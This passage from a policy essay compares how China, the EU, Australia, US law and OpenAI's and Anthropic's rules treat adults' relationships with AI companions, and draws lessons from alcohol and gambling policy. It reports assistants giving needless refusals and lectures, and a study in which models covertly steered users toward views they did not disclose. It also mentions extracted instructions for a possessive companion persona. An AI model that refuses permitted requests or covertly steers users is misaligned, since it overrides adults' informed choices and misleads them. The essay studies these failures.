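In practice, many Chinese adults lost companions that the measures allow. Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that the measures prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports announcements that the chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao were suspending their AI agent features. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend.

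Regulators can order a company to stop a service, and companies must submit a safety assessment before launching one or once it reaches 100,000 monthly users. For a company that earns most of its money from other products, removing the personas may have been easier. The fines can hardly explain such caution, since the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and applies only where someone's life or health has suffered.

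The vagueness of the rules may also have played a part. A general assistant that comforts someone every night might be providing "sustained emotional interaction", or it might just be polite. Singer and Sheehan describe one proposal for drawing the line, by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft Chinese technical standards. A conversation would count as emotional if at least two of these were true:

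1. The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
2. What it recognises affects its replies.
3. It replies in a "structured empathetic style".

Almost any considerate chatbot would meet the second and third conditions when a user is upset. Companies that wanted to avoid the rules under such a test would have to make their assistants colder to everyone.

Singer and Sheehan contrast China's reliance on detailed requirements and central oversight with California's reliance on lawsuits. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) finds that American law lets users decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese regulation treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their place among family and society. The paper describes the laws' aims well but understates how much companies decide in both countries. Li Linlin lost her AI boyfriend under a Chinese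 law that allowed her to have one, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from American users without any law requiring it to.

### The European Union and Australia

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious. This duty begins on 2 August 2026, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The Act does not require repeated reminders, so an adult who knowingly opens a companion app may never see a notice.

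Unlike the four American laws in the table, the Act protects adults from manipulation. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company can break these rules without intending to, because the effect of its system is enough.

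To show that a companion designed to hook users is illegal under these rules, the regulator would also have to show significant harm, so Geopolitechs goes too far in arguing that such a companion would clearly be illegal. The teaser from the goodbye experiments would probably not meet that standard, but a chatbot that gradually persuaded a lonely man to cut off his family might. The list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, though a lawyer could argue that it is part of someone's social situation. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as "high-risk", which would bring extra duties.

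Australia's online safety code mostly regulates the content AI produces and has few rules about users' attachment to it. Companies must assess how likely their AI is to produce material such as pornography or encouragement to self-harm. They must check users' ages if the risk is high, but can choose between checking ages and reducing the risk if it is medium. An adult who wants sexual role-play may therefore have to prove their age on one app and find that another has removed the feature for everyone. The maximum penalty under the code is A$49.9 million, more than a thousand times China's.

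### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment limits how American governments can restrict speech, but it doesn't limit private companies. OpenAI can refuse to let its chatbot play the role of a user's husband. A state that banned such role-play would probably have to defend the law in court.

Governments can rarely keep lawful speech from adults for their own good. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sales to the general public of books that might corrupt the young. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work. A ban on romantic AI replies to adults would be hard to defend under this test, since a state could try warnings or better crisis safeguards first.

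Age checks are easier to defend. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The six-justice majority applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, because they thought the law burdened adults only incidentally. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material and the law makes that harder.

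The ruling suggests that a state may require proof of age for erotic chat, but not that it may deny erotic chat to an adult who has given that proof, unless the content is legally obscene. Because the ruling concerned sexual material, a state would need a different argument to require identity documents from everyone who uses an affectionate but nonsexual AI companion.

All this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that Character.AI's output was speech, at least at that early stage of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's death. According to 段 and colleagues, the court also let the family treat the app as a defective product where their complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. But the judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no higher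 court reviewed the ruling.

The distinction between design and expression gives states some room to protect adults. Requiring an app to close when the user says goodbye regulates how the product works, while forbidding it to say "I love you" regulates what it expresses. The two can be hard to separate in a chatbot because its design often consists of words. For example, "I exist solely for you, remember?" is a way to keep someone chatting, but it is also something some adults want to hear.

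Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. Courts usually let governments require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts if doing so isn't too burdensome, and "this is an AI" is such a fact. That may be one reason states have relied so heavily on notices to protect adults.

### Informing, constraining and overriding

The duties in these laws affect adults in three ways. Some give adults information and leave the decision to them. Others constrain the company without taking away anything adults want. A few override adults' choices.

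| Duty | Where it applies to adults | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | US states, EU, China | Informs the user |
| Show regular reminders | Seven US states, China | Informs the user |
| Refer people at risk to crisis services | US states | Informs the user |
| Stop when the user asks to leave | China | Constrains the company |
| Avoid harmful manipulation | EU, China | Constrains the company |
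| Avoid inducing dependence | China | Constrains the company, but may override the user |
| Give notice before closing a service | China | Constrains the company |
| Check users' ages | Australia, for high-risk services | Overrides adults who refuse |
| Contact a relative or other emergency contact | China | Overrides the user |
| Generate no pornography | China | Overrides the user |

A rule against inducing dependence affects users differently depending on how a company complies. If the company stops its chatbot from acting hurt when people leave, users keep everything they came for. If it makes the chatbot cold to anyone who shows affection, it overrides the choice of users who wanted warmth. Chinese companies that removed their AI personas took the second approach to an extreme.

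Rules against encouraging suicide also override the wishes of a user who asks for encouragement. They are easy to justify by Feinberg's standard. Contacting a relative may be justified too when a suicide risk is an emergency. China's rule goes beyond this justification when it covers financial loss, since a competent adult may not want their family to know they lost money.

Notices respect an adult's choice, but they help only if the adult lacks the information or is no longer keeping it in mind. Companies have some evidence on whether reminders change anyone's behaviour.

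### A duty of care

Fraser and colleagues sort current rules into three groups by the problem they address. "Locks and blocks" are age checks and filters that keep people away from harmful content. Relational measures deal with unhealthy patterns between a user and a chatbot. Accountability measures, such as complaints procedures and reports to a regulator, hold companies responsible for their conduct. Fraser and colleagues find that no jurisdiction combines all three well. Australia has strong locks, blocks and accountability but few relational measures, while New York and California offer adults little beyond notices and crisis referrals.

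Critics mainly object that these laws focus on harm in single messages or in fixed groups such as children. Dependence usually develops over months of messages that are each harmless, and an adult who was fine in March may be vulnerable in June after a divorce. Notices do little to prevent this, because people can become deeply attached to something they know is a machine. Lawsuits can hold companies to account, but they are slow, expensive and stressful for people who have already suffered.

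Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's measures the most advanced on relationships, which include routing distressed users to less emotive models. But nobody outside the company can enforce those measures or see how well they work, and Fraser and colleagues have more confidence in routing than users' complaints about it justify. They prefer Australia's approach, in which industry drafts a code and a regulator approves and enforces it. One of them, Ciriello, discloses an honorary advisory role with that regulator.

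They propose that AI companion companies should also owe their users a general duty of care. A company would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in its users' best interests, and following a checklist would not be enough to prove this. They argue that the law often imposes obligations on those who profit from other people's reliance, and that a company selling friendship profits from very personal reliance.

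The duty could fill gaps in the law. None of the American laws in the table requires a company to give notice when it suddenly changes the personality of an adult's AI companion, even though the company could foresee the user's distress. The duty would also cover new forms of manipulation before legislatures listed them.

The phrase "best interests" is a problem because a company that decides what is best for its users may conclude that an adult would be better off without an AI husband. Fear of liability would also discourage it from offering romance, since a user who became dependent could sue, while one who was refused affection would find it hard to prove any loss. Companies might then remove romance for everyone, much as Chinese companies removed their personas.

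Fraser and colleagues suggest that familiar legal concepts such as reasonableness could limit the duty, but leave the details to later work. They note that companies will press for specific rules, and that Britain's plan for a broad duty on online platforms ended up as a list of such rules. The duty should include one specific limit, a requirement that companies respect an informed adult's choice of relationship, so that having the AI refuse affection is not automatically the safest course for the company. A court could not then hold a company responsible merely for letting a lonely man have an AI companion, but it could still do so for manipulating him, ignoring signs that he was suicidal or deleting the companion without warning.

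## How do AI companies tell their assistants to treat adults?

Most laws let companies decide how a chatbot answers an adult who asks it for affection. OpenAI and Anthropic explain much of their approach in long public documents, which they use to shape their models. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a "constitution" for Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude critiques and revises its own answers against the constitution during training.

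### What an adult may ask for

The Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Users can override rules at the two lowest levels, and the context of the conversation alone can override those at the lowest. OpenAI (2025) puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

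OpenAI tells ChatGPT to sound like a colleague and not a close friend unless the user wants something else. The ban on explicit erotica is a system rule, so an adult can't lift it by asking. The strictest rule on emotional use is a root rule called "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to October 2025. It forbids any kind of relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones. OpenAI's later revisions have mostly concerned teenagers, and its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* confirms that the general principles still cover adults.

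Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. It accepts that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but reserves them for a few high-stakes cases because models can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. The Decoder reports one of Anthropic's examples, a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Anthropic fears that a model trained on this rule would learn to protect itself from blame instead of helping the person. Claude's constitution lets users tell it to stop suggesting professional help, as long as nothing indicates that they are at risk.

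The table compares the main rules for adults. The Claude column combines the January 2026 constitution with the usage policy that took effect in September 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| By default | Comfort, and talk about loneliness or feelings for the chatbot | Emotional support, with some interest in the user's other support |
| On request | A more familiar tone; love stories without explicit sex | Blunter feedback; no suggestions of professional help; a named persona, if the app's operator sets one up |
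| Refused | Explicit erotica; claims of an exclusive bond | Erotic chat; denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks |
| Prompts concern | Signs of suicide, self-harm, delusion or mania; withdrawal from other people | Risk to life; dependence that the person would not endorse on reflection |

xAI, which makes Grok, has taken a very different approach. In July 2025, users extracted the instructions behind Ani, a flirtatious anime companion in the Grok app. The instructions cast the character as a jealous girlfriend in a "codependent" relationship with the user. xAI had not issued them as a public policy and may have changed them since. OpenAI, according to AI News, has warned that giving chatbots backstories and emotional depth could lead to "unhealthy dependence and confusion". But some adults want exactly that. Ayrin asked ChatGPT for a possessive boyfriend, whereas anyone who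 opened Ani got a possessive girlfriend without asking, so the stronger objection is to Ani's default.

Assistants don't always follow their companies' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts and AI judges, and found consistent gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* explains that a model's behaviour comes partly from deliberate design and partly from how that design generalises, which can have unintended results.

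One of the three goals OpenAI lists in the Model Spec is also to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, so the users who suspected that ChatGPT's guardrails were about liability had some reason to. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

### Would the user endorse it on reflection?

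What an adult wants now may conflict with what they want for their life. In Anthropic's constitution, the test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude should simply write it. If a person turns to Claude for comfort, Claude should give it while also showing that it cares whether they have other support.

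OpenAI's root rule is based on consequences instead. When a user asks whether it is okay to be falling for ChatGPT, OpenAI's model answer is yes, provided the feelings don't harm their real-life relationships or make them withdraw. The two standards usually give the same result, but they can give different results for a retired man who has thought it over carefully and prefers his chatbot to people. His reliance passes Anthropic's test because he endorses it. It could still break OpenAI's rule if the chatbot has weakened his desire for human company, and he can't waive a root rule. For him, OpenAI's rule is hard paternalism, while Anthropic's is closer to the soft kind because it is meant to follow the person's own values.

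Anthropic's test depends on correctly guessing what somebody would endorse. Claude makes that guess in the middle of a conversation, under guidance from a company with interests of its own, using only the transcript and perhaps some notes from earlier chats. It may not be able to tell whether a man who talks to it every night has nobody else or has a wife who works nights.

Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers can coerce people in the name of their own freedom by claiming to know what their "real" selves want. An AI company could likewise refuse any request by claiming that the user would thank it later. If it treats the user's objections as proof that they haven't reflected enough, nothing they say can count as evidence against that claim.

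The test works better when it relies on reflection that has actually happened. Suppose a woman told Claude in March that she wanted to rejoin her choir, and by June she has skipped it four times to stay in and chat. Her own words give Claude a reason to mention it. Living alone or chatting for hours would not be comparable evidence. If she hasn't said what she wants, Claude can ask her. Her answer will be imperfect, since the conversations may have shaped what she wants, but it is better evidence of her values than a guess, and Claude should accept it until something changes.

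### "You're my only friend"

Suppose a 45-year-old woman who moved to a new city last year tells an assistant that it is her only friend and asks it to say it loves her. She shows no sign of crisis.

The assistant could refuse, telling her it can't continue the conversation and she deserves care from real people. The Reddit user with the AI husband got a similar reply in August 2025. Refusing avoids a false declaration of love, but it turns away a woman who has just admitted she has no one else, and it does nothing to help her meet anyone. OpenAI's rules now discourage such replies. Under them, ChatGPT should never be preachy and, in conversations about mental health, should never change the subject or end the conversation.

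Or the assistant could tell her that it loves her too and understands her as other people never could. OpenAI gives a nearly identical reply as an example of a violation. In such a reply, the assistant claims a feeling it may not have and belittles everyone else she might get to know. The second fault is worse, and leaving out the comparison with other people would remove it.

Whether an assistant lies by saying "I love you" depends on what she is asking for. If she knows it is software and wants a love scene, neither company's rules treat the words as dishonest, because she doesn't expect them to be true. If she sincerely wants to know whether it loves her, both companies tell their models not to offer a comforting falsehood. However, users can override OpenAI's honesty rule, so she could explicitly tell ChatGPT to lie to her, though she could not override the rule on real-world ties.

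A better reply would be warm and honest. The assistant could tell her that a year in a new city without friends sounds hard, that it is an AI and can't truthfully say it loves her, and that it can keep her company this evening. It could then ask, once, whether she would like to know more people there. If she would, it can help her find a choir or plan how to invite a colleague for coffee. If she is happy as she is, it should return to whatever she wanted to talk about. If she says she sees no point in living without the assistant, the conversation has become a crisis and her safety comes first.

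This reply doesn't give her the three words she asked for, and she may find the explanation almost as painful as a refusal. Its warmth may also make her more attached, as warmth did for people in the UK trial. That trial compared degrees of warmth, not these three replies, so the case for the third is mainly moral. It doesn't deceive or abandon her, and it lets her decide how many friends she needs.

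### What reminders, warnings and referrals achieve

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as their main emotional support, and to encourage contact with other people. It has also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. Search Engine Journal reports that, by OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards after an update in October 2025. Those figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and from clinicians who reviewed replies. They indicate that ChatGPT more often suggests ringing a friend when OpenAI thinks it should, but they don't measure whether more people do so.

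Disclosure has a similar weakness. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which telling people that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. It also cites studies in which a chatbot's advice influenced people who knew it came from a chatbot. Telling users that a companion is an AI can therefore correct a false belief, but there is little reason to expect it to weaken their attachment. Warning them about a specific manipulation tactic may work better, since teasing goodbyes have less effect on people who notice that the app is manipulating them.

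There is even less evidence for break reminders. The month-long trials by MIT and OpenAI and by the Oxford team did not test them, and hardly anyone in those trials would have chatted long enough to trigger a three-hour reminder. In the trial that paid people to stop using AI assistants, two weeks without them made participants only slightly less lonely. Few of them used AI mainly for company, but the result makes it hard to believe that a reminder people can dismiss in a second would greatly change their social lives. OpenAI could test the reminders by showing them to a random half of its heaviest users and asking both halves a month later how they were sleeping and whom they had seen.

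### Lectures and unnecessary refusals

At least some current models rarely refuse harmless requests outright. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen 3.6, on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model refused 1.2% of them, and two versions the researchers had retrained to be safer refused 0.8% and 1.6%.

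But XSTest doesn't cover requests for affection, and a model can grant a request while patronising the user. OpenAI seems to have noticed this in its own products. In its release notes for a March 2026 update, it promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. A second update that month reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the teasing goodbyes of some companion apps. Assistants can also make excessive referrals, as when ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to ordinary questions about ADHD.

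People with AI companions whom Lee and colleagues surveyed and interviewed described new guardrails and model changes as more disruptive to their relationships than their social circles or public opinion. Most belonged to online communities devoted to AI relationships, so they probably mind these changes more than the average user would. Under OpenAI's written standard, which is sensible here, a user who asks whether it's okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with their wife should get a plain yes, with no remarks about values or personal growth.

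### Advice that covertly steers

A lecture at least makes the assistant's position obvious. The opposite failure is to push someone towards a view without disclosing it. In November 2026, Pradhan and colleagues at Amazon tested six models for this on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake.

They first made each model pick a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked it to argue for a given side, to discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, and to advise a user who faced the decision personally. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. This gave a pair of scores for each question, *a* when the user leaned towards the model's side and *b* when they leaned against it:

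Influence of the model's side = (*a* + *b*) / 2

Influence of the user's view = (*a* − *b*) / 2

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the model's side has an influence of 2 and the user's view has an influence of 1, so both users mostly hear the case for the model's side. A model that agreed completely with everyone would score 4 and −4, giving its own side an influence of 0 and the user's view an influence of 4.

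When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, whichever side they had picked. The industry usually tests for one-sidedness this way, so all six would pass. But when a user wanted help thinking a question through, the models' replies one-sidedly criticised the user's view 46% of the time if it conflicted with the model's pick, and 16% of the time if it matched. The table gives the results for conversations about hypothetical decisions.

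| Model | Replies that one-sidedly criticised the user's view | Share of those that disclosed a view of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |
| All six | 31% | 15% |

85% of the critical replies did not disclose that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 criticised users most often but was the most open about having a view. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply and almost never presented it as its own opinion. All the models argued for their side most strongly on moral questions, which are probably the closest of the five subject areas to the advice people want about love.

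Three of the models were open enough for the researchers to examine their internal calculations. The researchers could tell from these calculations which side a model had picked, even when its replies almost perfectly followed the user's view. In two of the three models, reversing the internal signal also reversed the advice, which is good evidence that the undisclosed position was shaping the advice.

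No real users read these replies, so the study doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The 85% also depends on a strict count, in which a reply disclosed a view only if both AI classifiers labeled it that way. But replies could easily be slanted in the same way in emotional conversations. A man might ask whether he should leave his AI girlfriend and mention that he would like to stay. If training has tilted the model against such relationships, it may give him four good reasons to leave and one weak reason to stay, and he may take this for a neutral summary.

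Pradhan and colleagues borrow the term "algorithmic paternalism" for a system that substitutes its judgement for the user's on questions with no right answer. This is worse than a refusal in one respect, because users can't argue with a position they haven't been told about. OpenAI's rules forbid it, since they count selective emphasis as a form of steering. Agreeing with users would not be much better, because they would leave more confident without having heard anything new. The assistant should set out both sides fairly, or give a view and label it as one.

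### Does acting like a friend give an assistant the right to intervene?

People accept interference from friends that they would resent from strangers. A friend may tell you that your boyfriend is bad for you, or take your phone when you are drunk and about to ring your ex. An assistant that someone has talked to every night for a year might seem to have earned the right to do the same.

But a friend's right to interfere rests on things that an assistant mostly lacks. A friend who speaks up about your boyfriend has met him, risks losing you, and has probably put up with similar interference from you. In Groll's terms, friends build up implicit permission over the years. A user who asks an assistant for a friendlier tone wants companionship and hasn't obviously agreed to supervision. The company also designed some of that friendliness. If acting like a friend conferred authority, a company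 could gain more power over its customers just by making its chatbot warmer.

An assistant needs no such permission to speak. Mill allowed anyone to advise or warn another adult, so the assistant may point out that a user has stopped mentioning her sister. If the assistant has made her fond of it, she will probably give its opinion extra weight, which is a reason to offer that opinion sparingly and openly. She can also invite more by telling it to nag her about going out, which is clearer permission than most friends get. Without that permission, it should not turn cold to push her towards other people or refuse to talk until she has made a phone call. It should contact her sister only if the user has agreed or the user's life is in danger.

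## What have policies on drugs, alcohol and gambling shown?

Some adults will continue a relationship with a chatbot even if their AI assistant, family or government advises against it. Drug services have faced a similar problem for decades with people who inject heroin, and many respond with harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer for those who continue it without requiring them to stop. The comparison with heroin is unflattering to AI companions and in some ways wrong, but researchers have studied the effects of drug, alcohol and gambling policies for years, while hardly anyone has yet measured the effects of limits on chatbots.

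### Where harm reduction came from

*Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* traces harm reduction back to clinics that supplied narcotics to dependent people in the early 1900s. Drucker and Crofts (2017), in *Are we anywhere near there yet?*, say AIDS was the main reason it became a movement in the mid to late 1980s. HIV spreads through shared needles, so a heroin user with a clean needle could avoid the virus without giving up heroin. The Netherlands and Britain acted first. *Harm reduction in the USA* reports that American activists began exchanging syringes themselves, and that researchers then gathered the data that persuaded state and local governments to pay for larger schemes. *Community Pharmacy Needle Exchange Programme* reports that 105 countries included harm reduction in their national policies by 2022.

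The central claim of harm reduction is that people who will not or cannot stop using drugs still deserve protection. Its supporters aim to reduce the damage that comes with drug use rather than drug use itself. They reject both the moral view that drug use is simply wrong and the traditional medical view that any illicit use is abuse.

The evidence for needle exchange is fairly good. In 2014, Esther Aspinall and colleagues pooled the available studies and found about a third less HIV transmission among people who used the exchanges, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the six better studies, transmission was 58% lower. These studies were observational, so people who used the exchanges may have differed from those who didn't. The public pays for the needles, and users lose nothing. Users also have no reason to switch to an unregulated supplier, because the exchange doesn't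 change the drug supply, which is already illegal.

### Does harm reduction condone the activity?

Harm reduction is neutral in the sense that a nurse can hand over a clean needle without deciding whether taking heroin is wrong. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Needle exchanges aim to prevent infections, and a critic might say that the main harm is the years a person spends wanting little except the drug. A critic of AI companions could likewise object to an app that handles suicidal users well and lets everyone say goodbye, but leaves them contentedly alone. Some practitioners depart from neutrality in the other direction. *A review of individual multidisciplinary team roles in alcohol and other drugs* describes them as recognising that drugs give pleasure and can serve a function in someone's life.

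The claim that harm reduction respects users is easier to defend. Nobody has to accept a clean needle, so offering one restricts no one's liberty. *Confronting the opioid epidemic* describes the aim of harm reduction as making users the primary agents in reducing their own harm. This defence applies to offers people can refuse, but not to a rule that changes a product for every customer, even if the regulator also calls that harm reduction.

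Critics reply that a government that hands out needles condones injecting. Some of the addiction specialists interviewed for *An approach to heroin use disorder intervention within the South African context* feared that needle exchanges might keep people using drugs. But a 2004 review by Alex Wodak and Annie Cooney for the World Health Organization found no convincing evidence of major unintended effects such as more drug use. Others object that the state should have no part in something wrong, no matter how many infections that prevents. Infection rates can't settle this moral objection, just as loneliness scores couldn't settle a legal moralist's objection to AI partners.

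The objection is stronger against a company than against a charity, because the company sells the risky product. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, warn that gambling firms could use unproven safety tools to market themselves as responsible. Customers might then feel safer than they are and gamble more. A company that sells a companion app could use break reminders in the same way to market itself as responsible.

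### A minimum price for alcohol

Scotland has set a minimum price per unit of alcohol (10 ml of pure alcohol) since May 2018, at first 50p and, since September 2024, 65p. In *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023) compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, up to the end of 2020. They estimated that the law reduced deaths caused wholly by alcohol by 13.4%, or about 156 a year, with a margin of error from 8.3% to 18.4%. Hospital admissions fell by 4.1%, which could be due to chance. The reductions were largest in the poorest 40% of areas.

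Alcohol sales fell by only 3%, but deaths could fall much further because the households that had bought the most also cut back the most. In *Evaluating the effects of minimum unit pricing in Scotland*, Stevely, Mackay and colleagues (2023) found no significant change in the share of drinkers in the highest-risk group. That can be consistent with fewer deaths, because a man who goes from 90 units a week to 70 is still in that group but may be less likely to die of liver disease. A small average change can therefore hide a large benefit to a few people, just as a near-zero average in the chatbot trials could hide harm to a few.

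Moderate drinkers lost little, because they buy little cheap alcohol. In Holmes, Morris and colleagues' *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (2026), a modelling study, drinkers below 14 units a week bought 1.3 units a week at 50p to 60p. Harmful drinkers, defined as women above 35 units and men above 50, bought 37.2. If those units cost 55p on average and nobody changed their habits, a 65p minimum would add:

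Moderate drinker: 1.3 × 10p = 13p a week

Harmful drinker: 37.2 × 10p = £3.72 a week

Minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland was hardest on some dependent drinkers with low incomes, who put alcohol before food, according to Public Health Scotland's *Minimum unit pricing reduces alcohol-related harm to health* (2023). The agency found no clear evidence of a substantial rise in illicit drug use across the population. Few people went to England for cheaper alcohol, and most of those who did lived near the border, according to its *Cross-border purchasing unlikely to affect alcohol consumption* (2022).

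The Scottish Parliament also set the law to expire after six years unless members voted to keep it, and it required ministers to report on the law's effects first. A legislature unsure about a limit on chatbots could do the same.

### Self-exclusion and user-set limits in gambling

Online casinos resemble companion apps more closely than pubs do, because they can watch each customer's behaviour, adjust the product and reach people alone at night. They also depend heavily on problem gamblers, who provide about 60% of gambling revenue according to estimates cited by Kraus, Loy and colleagues (2022) in *Self-exclusion from gambling*.

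Self-exclusion lets gamblers ban themselves from gambling for a set period. Kraus and colleagues reviewed it in seven countries and states and found that few people use it. In Norway, under 2% of gamblers had excluded themselves in 2019, and in Germany, an estimated 5% of people with a current gambling disorder had done so. Many people who exclude themselves still gamble. One study followed people with lifetime bans for an average of about six years and found that only 13% had not gambled at all.

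*What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* summarises a study of gamblers who banned themselves from gambling. About 20% stopped completely and another 67% cut down, which still helps someone who was losing their rent. Some would probably have cut down anyway, since people tend to ban themselves when things are at their worst. Moderate gamblers, who don't ban themselves, lose nothing. A ban is weaker when people can gamble elsewhere. Sweden's national register covers every licensed company, but unlicensed foreign sites don't check it.

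User-set limits have been less successful. Ivanova and colleagues randomly assigned new customers of an online gambling company to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. They followed 4,328 people, who mainly played slots, for 90 days. Of those prompted at registration, 45% set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those who received no prompt. But the prompted groups lost as much money as the unprompted group, even among the most active tenth of players.

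Some of the limits were low enough to matter, since 47% of the people who set one after a prompt at registration reached it at least once. But customers could raise or remove a limit after a seven-day wait, and about three in ten of that group did. They could also open an account elsewhere, which the researchers could not see. People who set a limit without a prompt lost more money than people who set none, so Ivanova and colleagues suggest that setting a limit unprompted may be a sign that someone needs help.

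### Mandatory limits and safer machines

In October 2024, the Dutch gambling regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, began expecting online gambling companies to block a customer's deposits for the rest of the month once their net deposits reached €700, or €300 for customers aged 18 to 24. A company can lift the block if it can assume that the customer can afford to continue. The regulator's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026) compares the months before and after the change.

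| | Before October 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts depositing more than the limit | 9.7% | 2.2% by March 2025 |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing over €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of company revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Monthly searches for illegal gambling sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

The share of accounts with losses under €100 a month hardly changed, so the limits seem to have had little effect on moderate gamblers. The companies bore much of the cost, with revenue in May 2025 16% below its level in the last month before the rules. But the loss figures are for accounts, and the average Dutch player has more than two, so some people who reached the limit with one company may have carried on with another.

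Others probably left the legal market. In late 2025, about 91% of players used only legal sites, but legal sites received 53% of the money, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*. If both estimates are right, a small group of heavy spenders, the people the limits were meant to protect, accounts for most of the illegal market. The regulator's chair, Michel Groothuizen, thought it "quite possible" that the affordability check pushed some players to other accounts or illegal sites. A tax rise in January 2025 may also have contributed.

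A limit is harder to escape when it covers every company. According to *Limit-setting in online gambling*, Finland, Norway and Germany are the only European countries with such limits. In *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*, Marionneau, Selin and colleagues (2024) found that when Finland's monopoly imposed loss limits on its gambling machines, its total revenue fell by about 9% of its early 2019 level. Players did not offset this in the long term by spending more on the monopoly's website. The researchers had only the monopoly's sales data, so they could not measure any money that went to foreign sites.

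Norway requires gamblers to set their own monthly loss limit, up to 20,000 kroner for people aged 25 and over, and the average limit was 3,600 kroner, according to SBC News (2025). Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* reports that the number of problem gamblers fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in the next survey, while fewer people used foreign sites. Norway had lowered its loss limits between the surveys, but it had also obstructed payments to foreign companies, so the limits alone cannot be credited with the fall. A safer legal product can also attract new customers. The online casino run by Norsk Tipping, the monopoly, grew from 200,000 players in 2020 to 400,000 in 2025, as SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026) reports.

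Some of the most striking results come from changes to the product. In July 2006, Norway banned slot machines from accepting banknotes, so players had to use coins. Turnover fell by 40%, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that the share of teenagers who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. According to the same review, gambling revenue rose in an Australian state that only limited the number of machines in each venue.

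Norway removed its old gambling machines in 2007. It later introduced about a fifth as many new ones, which required a player card and limited losses. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) estimated from telephone surveys that the share of people playing machines fell from 18.7% to 1.5%, while the share gambling on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%. Most people who stopped playing the machines evidently did not switch to foreign websites. But many of them must have been light players who enjoyed putting in a few coins at the supermarket and came to no harm.

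### What the same measures would mean for chatbots

The Finnish trial suggests that if a companion app asked new users how long they want to chat each evening, many would set a limit, but their behaviour might not change. If users had to wait before raising a limit, they would at least have to decide again on another day, and perhaps in another mood. The trial can't show whether such a delay helps, because everyone in it was subject to the delay.

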